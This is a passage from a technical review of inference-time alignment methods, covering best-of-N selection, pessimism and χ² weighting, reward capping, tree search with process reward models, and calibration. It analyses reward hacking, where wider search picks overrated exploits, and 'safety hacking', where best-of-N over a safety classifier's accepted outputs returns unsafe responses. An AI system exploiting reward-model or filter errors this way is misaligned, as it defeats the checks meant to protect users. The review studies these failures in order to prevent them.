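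According to the paper, optimism works better under light tails because high-scoring responses are rare and exponential weights, exp(r/β), favour them more strongly than linear weights, 1 + r/β. The paper argues that under heavy tails, exponential weights amplify the reward model's errors too much, so the linear weights associated with the χ² divergence are safer.

The argument for pessimism under heavy tails uses a formula for exponential weights that leaves out terms as large as those it keeps. The argument relies on an upper bound on regret that contains the average error ε, multiplied by a measure of how unequal the weights are, minus the gain in proxy reward. For large κ and β = 0.1, the paper's formulas put the extra error at 25ε/κ for exponential weights and 0.2ε/κ for linear ones. Including the missing terms lowers 25ε/κ to 1.1ε/κ. Exponential weights also gain more proxy reward,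 0.90/κ compared with 0.45/κ. At this β, the bound therefore favours linear weights only if ε is above about 0.5, which would be a very large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

To estimate κ for a prompt, the program sorts the N scores from highest to lowest and applies the Hill estimator to the top K, where K is about √N:

κ̂ = (1/K) × the sum over i = 1, …, K of ln[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_(i))].

If K = 2 and the three highest scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, κ̂ is 1.04. If they are 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40, it is 0.03. The program then sets

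α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀)

and draws a response with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) r/β]^(1/(α−1)).

These weights come from the Tsallis divergence, which approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and equals the χ² divergence at α = 2. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0 when α is close to 1, 36 times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 2. The rule for α = 2 differs from InferenceTimePessimism, which excludes responses that score below a threshold.

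The researchers tested Best-of-Tails with three base models and four reward models on the same three benchmarks as Huang and colleagues, with N up to 1,024. They report the main results as curves, without accuracy figures. The true reward of best-of-N tended to rise and then fall, while InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and did not then fall. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with a reward model as the judge.

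It is unclear whether estimating the tail produced these gains. The researchers set κ₀ to the median κ̂ across prompts, which gives half the prompts an α above 1.5 and half an α below it, however good or bad the reward model is. The main comparison also lacks the obvious control of using α = 1.5 for every prompt.

The method also assumes that the tail of the scores carries information about the errors. Sometimes it does, since a raw score of 50 is clearly wrong if the true reward is always 0 or 1. But κ measures how many responses score near the maximum, and on an easy prompt those high scores may be correct. In the exploit example, if the highest possible score is 2, κ̂ is about 0.007 with 4,096 samples. With κ₀ = 0.1, this sets α to 1.06, which is close to full optimism, although the top-scoring responses are all wrong. The method would set the same α if those responses were all right,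 because their scores would be the same.

### Capping the reward

Capping the reward requires neither labels nor an estimate of uncertainty. If every reward r lies between 0 and B, weighting responses by exp(r/β) makes each one at most e^(B/β) times as likely as under the base model, and the KL divergence from the base model is at most B/β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these bounds to limit reward hacking in reward-guided decoding.

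ARGS, one of the decoders tested, scores the text with each of the most likely next tokens added, then picks the token with the highest log-probability plus score/β. If scores range from 0 to a cap B, a token can win only if its probability is at least e^(−B/β) times that of the most likely token. For 1/β = 2, that minimum is 1.8% of the most likely token's probability with a cap of 2, and 0.005% with a cap of 5.

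Wang and colleagues ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B and raised the strength, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2. GPT-4 compared the responses to 300 prompts with the base model's. Without a cap on each token's score, the reward rose at higher strengths, but the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied fell below 40%. Caps of 2 and 5 lowered the reward but raised the win-or-tie rate at the larger strengths. With a cap of 2, Wang and colleagues saw no reward hacking even at high strengths.

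A plain cap also removes differences between good responses, because every score above it becomes the same. In another test, capping raised the average reward from 3.26 to 3.29 for ARGS but lowered it from 3.10 to 2.96 for controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.). The base model alone averaged 2.95, so the cap removed almost all the benefit of controlled decoding.

Wang and colleagues therefore also reshape the scores below the cap. They prove that, for a given B and β, the highest expected proxy reward comes from scoring every response above a threshold as B and every response below it as 0. The threshold must equal the average original score that the steered model then earns. In practice they estimate it from ten candidates and smooth the step. GPT-4 rated the resulting responses at least as good as those from the original scores in 67% of comparisons on average. This counts ties as successes,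 so two equally good methods would score above 50%. Wang and colleagues had also fixed β at the best value before the original scores led to hacking, so the comparison is weak evidence that reshaping the scores protects against hacking.

This scheme still depends on choosing B/β well. In the exploit example, B/β = 7 puts the threshold just below 1. Correct responses and exploits then get the same reward, and accuracy is 99.6%. At B/β = 9, the threshold rises above 1, only exploits earn the reward, and accuracy drops to 4%.

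### Filters that search can exploit

A filter in effect applies an unlimited penalty to whatever a classifier rejects. For example, a program can sample N responses, discard those that a safety classifier rejects, and return the highest-scoring one that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that a wider search can also exploit the classifier's mistakes. The paper uses "safety hacking" for cases where the returned response passes the classifier but is unsafe.

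The filter first lets a few unsafe responses through, and the reward model may then score them above the safe ones. Let a(t) be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b(t) be the same probability for an unsafe sample. The search must return an unsafe response if at least one accepted unsafe sample scores above t and no accepted safe one does. Therefore, for any t,

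P(unsafe response) ≥ (1 − a(t))^N − (1 − a(t) − b(t))^N.

If 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the probability of selecting an unsafe response is at least 63% with N = 100 samples and 99% with N = 500. More generally, this probability approaches 1 as N grows if a score threshold can be chosen for each N so that, among samples that pass the filter and score above it, the expected number of safe ones shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit.

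A filter with high average accuracy can still fail when many samples are drawn. For any small share s, Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the filter wrongly accepts only that share of responses, yet drawing about 3/s samples makes an unsafe result 95% likely.

They then tested the effect with 714 adversarial prompts and up to 256 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard filtered the responses, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark served as a proxy for true safety. When a reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted responses, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When another reward model, Skywork, ranked the same responses, the share fell to 6.8%.

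At N = 256, the search had only unsafe responses to choose from in 1.6% of cases with either reward model, so exposure to unsafe responses does not explain the difference. An unsafe response outscored an available safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. This is also evidence against setting the level of pessimism from the overall tail of the scores. The outcome depended on whether safe or unsafe responses scored highest, and a tail estimate that pools the two groups cannot distinguish these cases.

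Staying close to the accepted responses limits the damage. If a share s of them is unsafe, and C is the coverage coefficient measured against the accepted responses instead of all responses, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

s + √((C − 1) s (1 − s)).

With s = 1% and C = 2.5, the bound is 13%, however large N is. It never falls below s, because the rule does not distinguish safe from unsafe responses among those it accepts. Wachi and colleagues also tried a χ²-regularised version of the search. With Skywork, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. The regularisation did harm there because Skywork's ranking was already fairly good at keeping unsafe responses from the top.

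### What a learner can get from labels alone

Most of the theory in the previous sections starts from a reward model with a given error. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) start from labelled data instead and ask when it is enough to learn how to choose a good response. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the base model produces a good one with probability at least γ for each prompt. The learner sees k responses to each of m training prompts, each correctly labelled. It must then pick a good response from k new ones, failing at most a fraction δ of the time.

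The learner is given a class of reward functions that includes the true one. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the class's "alignment dimension" is finite. This dimension is the size of the largest set of response pairs such that, whichever response in each pair is labelled good and the other bad, some reward function in the class matches all the labels. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, the learner cannot use the labels on some pairs to infer the labels on the rest.

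Their method learns to compare responses instead of scoring them one by one. At test time, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If the comparisons are right whenever one response is good and the other is bad, the winner is good as long as any candidate is. With B bad candidates, each good one wins at least B comparisons, while a bad one can beat only the other B − 1 bad ones.

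The method has no pessimism setting, but the number of candidates, k, still matters. To fail at most 5% of the time, the method needs 10 candidates if 40% of responses are good and 369 if 1% are. The number of training prompts in the guarantee grows roughly with k², so the second case needs over a thousand times as many prompts as the first. The proof shows that this many prompts are enough, though fewer might be too.

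Hanneke and colleagues also compare this approach with pessimism, which gives each candidate the lowest reward consistent with the labels. In one example, the possible responses to each prompt are numbered, and all those up to an unknown cut-off are good. Pessimism succeeds by taking the lowest-numbered candidate, which must be good if any is. A fixed good-or-bad reward function learned in advance can fail, because the cut-off for a new prompt can't be inferred from the labels.

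Pessimism fails in another example, where each prompt has two possible responses, A and B. On every prompt but one, A is good and B may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, which the learner cannot identify in advance, B is good and A may be either. For a new prompt, the labels therefore leave open that only A is good or that only B is. The lowest possible reward is 0 for both, so pessimism has no basis for choosing, because the worst case gives one possible exception as much weight as the rule that holds on every other prompt. A learner could do well by picking A unless the labels showed that this prompt was the exception.

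These results require a good-or-bad label for each response. Preference data usually contain only comparisons, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open which reward functions a learner could handle with comparisons alone. The results also assume that the labels are always right, so the theory does not cover judges who make consistent mistakes.

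## Uncertainty in step-by-step search

Best-of-N applies the reward model once, to finished responses. Beam search, tree search and token-level decoding usually apply it throughout the response, and may pick an overrated candidate each time. In a step-by-step version of the exploit example, 0.1% of candidate steps are wrong but outscore every correct one. If the search draws 16 candidates for each step, keeps the highest-scoring one and never backtracks, it has a 1.6% chance of drawing an exploit at any one step, but a 27% chance of drawing at least one over 20 steps.

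Step-by-step search also moves much further from the base model's usual text than best-of-N does. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. A search that picks one of 16 candidates at each step can multiply the likelihood by up to 16 each time, so after ten steps a partial response can be about a trillion times as likely as it is under the base model. A reward model that is accurate on average over the base model's text may be badly wrong about such partial responses.

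### How small errors add up

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of minor errors that grow with the length of the response. Both use token-level decoding that draws each token in proportion to its probability under the base model times the value of the resulting text.

In the first example, the base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c. With correct values, the decoder would write a and b equally often. Suppose the learned value is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. The decoder then writes a 52.4% of the time, and its output distribution moves further from the correct one as responses get longer. The total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probability they give any event, is about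 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. The true reward is unaffected because the decoder still never writes c.

In the other example, the decoder does lose reward. Each token is 0 or 1, and the reward is the share of ones. The ideal sampler, which trades reward against staying close to the base model, produces 73% ones. Suppose the learned value is one token late, so that each text gets the correct value of the text without its last token. The learned value then doesn't depend on the current token, so the decoder produces only 50% ones, like the base model.

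Real reward models seem to have similar problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the process reward model made for it. Tree search used more compute than best-of-N but was not significantly more accurate, and the scores became less reliable deeper into a solution. The test had only 23 problems, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain. But the larger comparison by Yu, Li and Wang also found that guided search eventually falls behind repeated sampling.

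### Penalty or bonus?

A search program that estimates the uncertainty of each score can avoid branches with doubtful scores or investigate them further. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real beam search. A process reward model scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct alternative at 0.76. The estimated standard deviation was 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the scores to 0.67 and 0.73, so the correct step ranks higher. Adding one raises them to 1.03 and 0.79, widening the wrong step's lead.

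Penalising uncertainty can also hurt correct steps. In another of their examples, a correct step with unusual wording got a low score and a high uncertainty. A penalty would lower its score further, while a bonus for uncertainty might keep it in the search.

The case for a bonus comes from reinforcement learning with a live environment. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extend the search used by AlphaZero, which already favours branches that it has rarely visited. That preference concerns visits within the current search, and says nothing about whether the value model has learned about a branch. Oren and colleagues therefore choose branches by

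q + βσ + (the usual term for rarely visited branches),

where q is the branch's average value and σ its epistemic uncertainty. The program calculates σ by passing uncertainty up the tree along with the values:

variance at a position = variance of the immediate reward + γ² × variance at the next position.

If the rewards are known exactly and γ = 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.2 three steps ahead becomes 0.9³ × 0.2 ≈ 0.15 at the top. The program then averages these standard deviations over all visits to a branch. If the errors were independent, 25 visits with a standard deviation of 0.2 each would reduce the uncertainty to 0.04. Oren and colleagues leave it at 0.2 because the same value model supplied all 25 estimates, and simulating a branch more often does not make that model more accurate.

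The uncertainty shrinks only when the agent acts on the bonus, sees what happens and retrains. In one test, the agent had to write programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and earned a reward only for a program that passed all the test cases. With the bonus, it solved the harder of two tasks in far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. It did even better when its uncertainty measure counted only how often it had seen a program's inputs and outputs, rather than the full state.

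Oren and colleagues used the bonus only to gather experience. When they measured performance, they chose branches without it. For offline learning they propose a negative β, which turns the bonus into a penalty, but their experiments cover only exploration.

Feedback can make an uncertain branch worth trying. For example, branch A might succeed 60% of the time, while branch B is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 10%. Someone who can try B often enough to learn its success rate can then use the better branch, and will succeed 75% of the time on average. Someone with a single attempt and no feedback should choose A, because B succeeds only 50% of the time on average.

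When a search program uses a language model to answer a mathematics question, it usually doesn't find out whether the answer is right. It can extend a doubtful branch, but this only gives it more scores from the same reward model, and those scores may be less reliable at greater depth. If the completed solutions agree with each other, that is some evidence that the answer is right, but it doesn't confirm it.

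Some tasks, such as writing code with tests or proofs that a computer can check, do provide real feedback during the search. *Uncertainty-Aware Test-Time Search for Optimization Problem Solving* (Linlin Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree search that turns a problem stated in words into mathematics and then into code. A language model supplies scores and uncertainty estimates, and a solver checks whether the result is feasible. The solver's feedback is real but incomplete, because a feasible formulation can still describe the wrong problem.

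### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws a random value for each candidate from the value model's range of plausible values, and keeps the candidate with the highest draw. It adds neither a penalty nor a bonus. If the plausible values in the example of Song and colleagues follow normal distributions, Thompson sampling keeps the correct step 31% of the time, but would never keep it without the randomness.

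Group Thompson Sampling applies this idea to language model search, using a value model that outputs an uncertainty with each value. In an early test on GSM8K, its coverage with 16 samples was 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples, so final accuracy may be lower if an unreliable scorer picks a wrong one.

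The randomness itself may explain part of the gain. Yu, Li and Wang had already found that choosing almost at random kept more viable partial solutions than choosing by score. A useful control would be a selection rule that is equally random but does not use the uncertainty.

### Scoring doubtful steps again

Song and colleagues estimate uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off a small share of a network's internal values. Leaving it on during the search makes the reward model return a slightly different score each time, and they use the spread of these scores as the uncertainty estimate.

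1. Score each partial solution seven times, and calculate the average and the variance.
2. Treat a solution as doubtful if its variance is above 0.003. (The paper's formula applies this threshold to the standard deviation, but its own example makes sense only if it applies to the variance.)
3. Add a bonus to the average of each doubtful solution. If the total is no more than 0.04 below the best average among the other solutions, score the doubtful solution more times.
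4. Divide the next steps among all the partial solutions in proportion to exp(average score/0.2).

The bonus is 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K), where t is the current step number and K is the number of scores so far. At step 10, with seven scores, it is 0.24. The bonus for a doubtful solution does not depend on how much its scores vary.

Uncertainty therefore affects only which solutions get more scores. If the average for the wrong step in the example stays at 0.85, that step gets 61% of the continuations and the correct one gets 39%. The correct step does better than it would in a beam search that keeps only the top candidate, but the improvement comes from dividing up the continuations. An earlier method called REBASE also does this, without any uncertainty estimate.

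Song and colleagues prove that the loss from unfamiliar partial solutions grows in proportion to the number of steps T under ordinary search, but only about as fast as √(T ln T) under their selection rule. The second result assumes that the average score over plausible reward models equals the true reward. If that average is 0.85 for a wrong step, scoring the step a thousand times will not correct the error. The rule in the theorem also adds the same bonus to every candidate, so it always picks the one with the highest average score, and the theorem in effect describes the benefit of averaging out noise.

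A second version of the method uses a small neural network to adjust the settings at each step instead of keeping them fixed. The network was trained by reinforcement learning on MATH training problems, with a reward for correct answers and a small penalty for computing time.

The experiments cover 15 combinations of five language models and three process reward models. Song and colleagues gave every method the same amount of computation, counting 18 scoring passes as equal to generating one step. The table shows accuracy averaged over all 15 combinations and over budgets from 4 to 256 candidates. DORA is a search method that spreads its budget over distinct lines of reasoning, and AIME 2024 is a set of difficult competition problems.

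| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| REBASE | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Dropout, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Dropout, learned settings | 72.4% | 17.4% |

(The paper's text gives 73.7% for the last MATH-500 figure, but its detailed results average 72.4%.)

The version with learned settings beat all the earlier methods in every combination, on both benchmarks. The version with fixed settings did too, except in one combination where DORA was slightly ahead on MATH-500. When Song and colleagues removed the dropout scores from the fixed version, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 2.1 to 6.8 points in three combinations. The loss was largest when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions and Math-Shepherd scored them.

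In that test, the version without dropout used a single score while the full method averaged seven or more, so the uncertainty estimates may not have caused the gain. Averaging could improve the ranking for the same reason that the mean of an ensemble does. Accuracy also levelled off at about seven initial scores, which would fit either explanation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the averages but choosing at random which solutions to score again.

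### An uncertainty model that failed during search

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, found no benefit from a similar idea. It also calls its method uncertainty-aware tree search, but the method works differently. A separate "process uncertainty model" predicts when the process reward model's scores are unreliable. The search then generates more continuations at those points, in the hope that exploring further will resolve the uncertainty, whereas standard beam search generates the same number everywhere.

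The uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data, but it brought no improvement in the search. With language models tuned to follow instructions, the method only matched beam search. With models trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, it did consistently worse as computation grew.

The researchers suggest that the uncertainty model fails for the same reason as the reward model. The search favours partial solutions with high scores, which moves it away from the data both models were trained on. The reward model then overrates some of these solutions, and the uncertainty model doesn't detect the errors. Lu and colleagues saw a milder form of this in offline reinforcement learning, where the uncertainty estimates for one simulated robot tracked errors less well on cases an optimiser had exploited.

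Another possible cause would apply even if the uncertainty estimates were perfect. Generating more continuations at a doubtful point means selecting from more candidates with an unreliable reward model. If 5% of the continuations there are exploits, the chance of generating at least one is 19% with 4 continuations and 56% with 16. Extra exploration helps only if the search selects continuations using something better than the original scores.

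An experiment could distinguish the two causes by replacing the uncertainty model's estimates with the reward model's actual errors, measured by completing each partial solution many times and checking the answers. If the search then improved with more computation, the uncertainty estimates would be the cause. If it still got worse, the cause would be the decision to add branches.

This negative result is compatible with the gains that Song and colleagues report, because they used only instruction-tuned language models and their method uses extra computation to repeat scores rather than to add branches at doubtful points. But the negative result is more relevant to current systems, since reinforcement learning on checkable answers is now a standard way to train reasoning models. It is also the only direct evidence here about how an uncertainty estimate performs with such models.

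The reason these models fared worse is less clear. Their solutions may look less like the reward model's training data, or they may already be so accurate that a misleading search loses more correct answers than it gains. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* concludes that uncertainty estimates must stay reliable under the distribution shift that the search causes, which a test on held-out data cannot establish.

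### Training values for the search

Training can also make the value model itself cautious. Implicit Language Q-Learning (2022) trains on recorded text with a conservative Q-learning term, which lowers the value of tokens that the text does not support. During decoding, it multiplies the base model's probability for each token by exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is the value after adding the token and V is the value of the text so far. With β = 4, the probability of a token that lowers the expected reward by 0.5 falls by a factor of about seven relative to that of a token that leaves it unchanged.

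This method does not need to estimate uncertainty during the search, but it still depends on the recorded text. A long series of individually plausible tokens can lead to a combination that the recorded text does not contain. A larger β makes that more likely, because the decoder then follows the learned values further from the base model.

Retraining the value model on the search's own outputs addresses the shift directly. Iterative Value Function Optimization, a method from 2025, alternates between generating responses with value-guided decoding and training the value model on the rewards for those responses. This would find errors quickly in the exploit example, where best-of-512 returns an exploit 40% of the time. Ten labelled outputs from that search would include about four exploits, whereas ten random responses would have a 1% chance of including any.

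The new value model guides a different search, which may find different errors, so one round is rarely enough. Each round also needs correct labels. A program can supply them for questions with known answers, but other questions require another reward model, and retraining would then copy that model's mistakes.

Better training data can make guided search work well even without retraining or estimating uncertainty. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces. The search compares blocks of text instead of single steps, because long reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps. With DeepSeek's reasoning models, it used extra computation better than best-of-N or majority voting, which returns the most common answer.

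The search ends with a weighted majority vote, in which each finished solution adds its score to the total for its answer. The vote may explain part of the success. In the exploit example, 512 samples contain about 205 correct responses and usually no more than one or two exploits, so a vote almost never picks an exploit. The vote would give less protection if many solutions shared the same overrated answer.

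### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues change the search so that it can undo its mistakes. Their method, VGB, treats decoding as a random walk through all possible beginnings of a response. From the current text y, the program can remove the last token or add a new token z, with the weights

- V(y) for removing the last token;
- π_ref(z | x, y) × V(y, z) for adding z.

Half the time the program does nothing, so the walk doesn't strictly alternate between odd and even lengths. Otherwise it makes one of the possible moves, chosen with probability proportional to the move's weight.

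When the values are correct, the value of a text equals the average value one token later, so the program is equally likely to go forwards or back. If it instead reaches a false beginning with an inflated value of 0.65, and the values one token later average only 0.1, it goes back with probability 0.65/(0.65 + 0.1), or 87%. The method has no separate uncertainty estimate and detects an overrated beginning from the lower values that follow it.

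In the long run, the walk moves between a text and its one-token extension equally often in both directions. A complete response connects only to the text one token shorter, so the walk visits it in proportion to π_ref(y | x) × V(y), where V(y) is the value of the complete response. The values of unfinished texts cancel out, so they affect how long the walk takes but not the relative frequency of complete responses.

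This gives a strong guarantee if the true reward of every complete response is available and each intermediate value is within a constant factor of the correct one. For a response of H tokens, the number of moves grows roughly as H². If a walk stops at an unfinished text, the program has to repeat it, which brings the total to about H³. A modified walk reduces this to about H². Ordinary token-level decoding takes H moves, so the extra computation is considerable for long responses.

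Requiring values to be correct within a constant factor is demanding. If the beginning of a response has a true value of 0.001 and a learned value of 0.1, the squared error is only about 0.01, but the learned value is wrong by a factor of 100. Rohatgi and colleagues relax the condition by requiring this accuracy only on average over the responses that the ideal sampler would write. The weaker guarantee ensures only that most of those responses keep a reasonable probability. They also prove that a small average squared error is not enough for any efficient method.

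When the final scores are also learned, backtracking cannot correct errors in them. In the exploit example, the walk would still return exploits, but only 0.3% of the time, because it samples in proportion to the score instead of searching for the highest one. The protection here comes from sampling, much as it does in χ² weighting, rather than from backtracking.

The experiments mostly measure whether VGB produces the right mix of responses. In the a, b, c example with a learned value model, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than token-level decoding, and its advantage grew with length. Rohatgi and colleagues also trained a small language model on a balanced-brackets task and tested it on an unusual beginning. None of the block-based searches they tried beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

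In another experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than token-level decoding, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but did no better on the types of data in the tests. Both methods could check the final result, so every test case was valid. These results support the claim that backtracking reduces the accumulation of errors, but they do not show whether it prevents reward hacking when nobody can check the answer.

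### Errors that more search cannot remove

He and colleagues split the regret of beam search into regret from losing the best response during the search and regret from choosing the wrong response at the end. At each position, their search keeps the b partial responses with the highest estimated probability and discards any token whose estimated probability falls below a threshold. It uses the reward model only at the end.

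Let L be the length of the response, N the number of samples at each position, and C_max one divided by the lowest probability that the base model gives to any token of the best response. The regret is at most the sum of a search error and a reward model error:

search error ≤ L exp(−N/(2 C_max L²)) + (2 C_max/b) exp(−κ²N/(48 C_max)),

reward model error = ε_opt + 2√(C ε²).

The first part of the search error is the risk that the threshold removes a token of the best response, and the second is the risk that the search drops the beginning of that response in favour of others. The number κ measures how much more probable the best beginning is than the competing ones. In the reward model error, ε_opt is the error on the best response, ε² is the average squared error on the base model's responses, and C is one divided by the probability of the whole best response.

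More samples shrink the search error exponentially but do not reduce the reward model error. Suppose the base model gives each token of the best response a probability of 0.8, and ε² is 0.01. For 10 tokens, C is 9.3 and the second part of the reward model error is 0.61. From 15 tokens on, this part exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. He and colleagues prove that a term proportional to √(C ε²) is unavoidable in some cases.

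The bound can be much worse than what happens in practice. In a simulation with the same token probability and reward model error, beam search held up well as responses got longer, while the accuracy of best-of-N dropped quickly. Without the threshold, the number of samples beam search needs at each position can grow with the square of C_max, but the threshold reduces this to roughly proportional growth if the other quantities stay fixed. The threshold is a form of conservatism because it keeps the search away from tokens that the base model rarely writes, and it doesn't require estimating the reward model's uncertainty.

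The theory depends on the strong assumption that, at every length, the base model gives the beginning of the best response a higher probability than any other beginning. He and colleagues also analyse a version that returns the most probable finished response without using a reward model. Under the same assumption, its regret goes to zero as the number of samples grows. The reward model is useful mainly when the best response is not the most probable one, but in such cases a search that ranks beginnings by probability may discard the best response before the reward model scores it. He and colleagues give an example where a search that keeps one beginning discards the best response this way at least 75% of the time, no matter how many samples it draws.

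## Errors in the rollout model

The value of an unfinished response depends on how it is completed. A step scorer trained on one language model's continuations may be wrong about another's, even if it predicts the first model's perfectly. An agent that predicts how a website will respond can also choose badly if the real website behaves differently. In both cases the rollout model is wrong, and a penalty for uncertainty about the reward may not reflect this error.

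### Continuations from a different model

In the pens problem, training on a stronger model's continuations narrowed the gap between the right step and the false one without reversing their order. But the mismatch between the stronger model and the base model can also reverse it. Suppose the stronger model completes a short algebraic solution correctly 80% of the time and a longer arithmetic one 70% of the time, while the base model manages 20% and 60%. A scorer that perfectly predicts the stronger model's success rates will favour the algebraic solution, which the base model usually gets wrong.

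Lowering every score by a fixed rule, such as halving it, would not help because algebra would still rank first, so the correction has to depend on the text.

The most direct remedy is to have the base model write the rollouts during the search, but a few rollouts give only a rough estimate. If a step has a 10% chance of success, eight continuations will include three or more successes about 4% of the time. Among 50 such steps, about two will appear to have a success rate of about 38% or more, and a search will favour those two. The search also requires a way to judge the endings, because the correct answer is not available. Calibration generates and judges rollouts in advance, on problems with known answers.

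### Quantile regression

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how far a widely used process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, overrates unfinished solutions by six language models. They had each language model continue its own partial solutions several times and compared the reward model's score with the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Their main measure, the Brier score (the average squared difference between the two), averaged 0.17 on MATH500 and 0.31 on the harder AIME problems. Overestimates made up 97% of the squared error on AIME.

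Park and colleagues say that the overestimation is worse for weaker language models. The MATH500 results mostly fit this, with a Brier score of 0.24 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.10 for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. But on AIME, the largest error (0.41) was for R1-Qwen-7B, which was also the most accurate of the six models on a single attempt. Weak models' failure to finish therefore can't fully explain the overestimation. R1-Qwen-7B writes long chains of reasoning that may be unlike the reward model's training data. Hard labels, which need only one successful continuation, could also cause a scorer to overestimate, even if the model stayed the same.

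To calibrate the scorer, they collected continuations for 500 training problems from the language model that would do the search. They then replaced the scorer's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate. For a quantile level β, a prediction r̂ and a measured success rate p, the training loss is

β × max(0, p − r̂) + (1 − β) × max(0, r̂ − p).

At β = 0.1, an overestimate is penalised nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the best prediction is low enough that the true rate falls below it only 10% of the time. At β = 0.5, the best prediction is the median. Using the median reduced the average Brier score to 0.10 on MATH500 and 0.06 on AIME. The AIME figure is less impressive than it looks, because scoring every step near zero would also do well on problems that the models almost never solve.

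Best-of-N needs only the order of the candidates, so Park and colleagues used the calibrated scores for something else, which was to decide how many samples each problem needs. If each sample is right with probability p, the number required for a probability C of getting at least one right answer is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

They set C to 0.99, used the cautious 10% quantile for p, and drew at most 64 samples. The original, uncalibrated scores then picked the winner. Three of the six models on MATH500 show the effect:

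| Language model | One sample | Best-of-64 | N from original scores | N from calibrated scores | Average N, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

The original scores were so optimistic that a sampling budget based on them was about one sample per problem. Calibrating the scores kept most of the benefit of 64 samples with less compute.

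This kind of caution does not protect against reward hacking and can make it worse. A low estimate of the chance of success, p, leads to more samples, which makes best-of-N more likely to select an exploit. On the hard version of the exploit example, where 1% of responses are correct, the formula gives N = 459 if the estimate of p is exact, and best-of-N is then 63% accurate. If a cautious estimate puts p at 0.5%, N rises to 919 and accuracy falls to 40%. The experiments capped N at 64, well below this range.

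Searching too widely may also have reduced accuracy in the beam search experiment. With R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, a fixed-width beam search reached 70.2% accuracy. Two adaptive versions reached 83.2% and 85.4% with 36% and 40% of the computation, respectively. Because they kept fewer candidates at each step, overrated steps may have had less chance to displace good ones. The advantage was large only for the two R1 models, and the experiment did not test this explanation.

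### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression fits each quantile separately, so the predicted 60% quantile can end up below the 50% one. It also provides only the levels chosen before training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one probability distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. For single numbers, the map that moves values least preserves their order, so the median moves to the median. Learning such a map gives every quantile at once, and a higher quantile can never get a lower value. Ma and colleagues learn a map from the original scores to the measured success rates and let it vary with the reward model's hidden state, so the correction depends on the text.

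With the same process reward model and six language models, Ma and colleagues' optimal transport method reduced the Brier score by an average of 43.6% on MATH500 and 65.9% on AIME, while their version of quantile regression reduced it by 24.7% and 46.9%. But the figures Park and colleagues published for their own quantile regression work out to average reductions of 40% and 83%. The two studies started from different uncalibrated errors, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they cast doubt on whether optimal transport is the better method. Ma and colleagues' MATH500 figures also include problems from the training set. With a different reward model, ReasonEval-7B, their method raised the error for Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH500 from 0.14 to 0.22.

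Ma and colleagues also use the calibrated estimates to choose the number of samples. Instead of a single p, they take the whole range of plausible values p₁, …, p_M and find the smallest N for which

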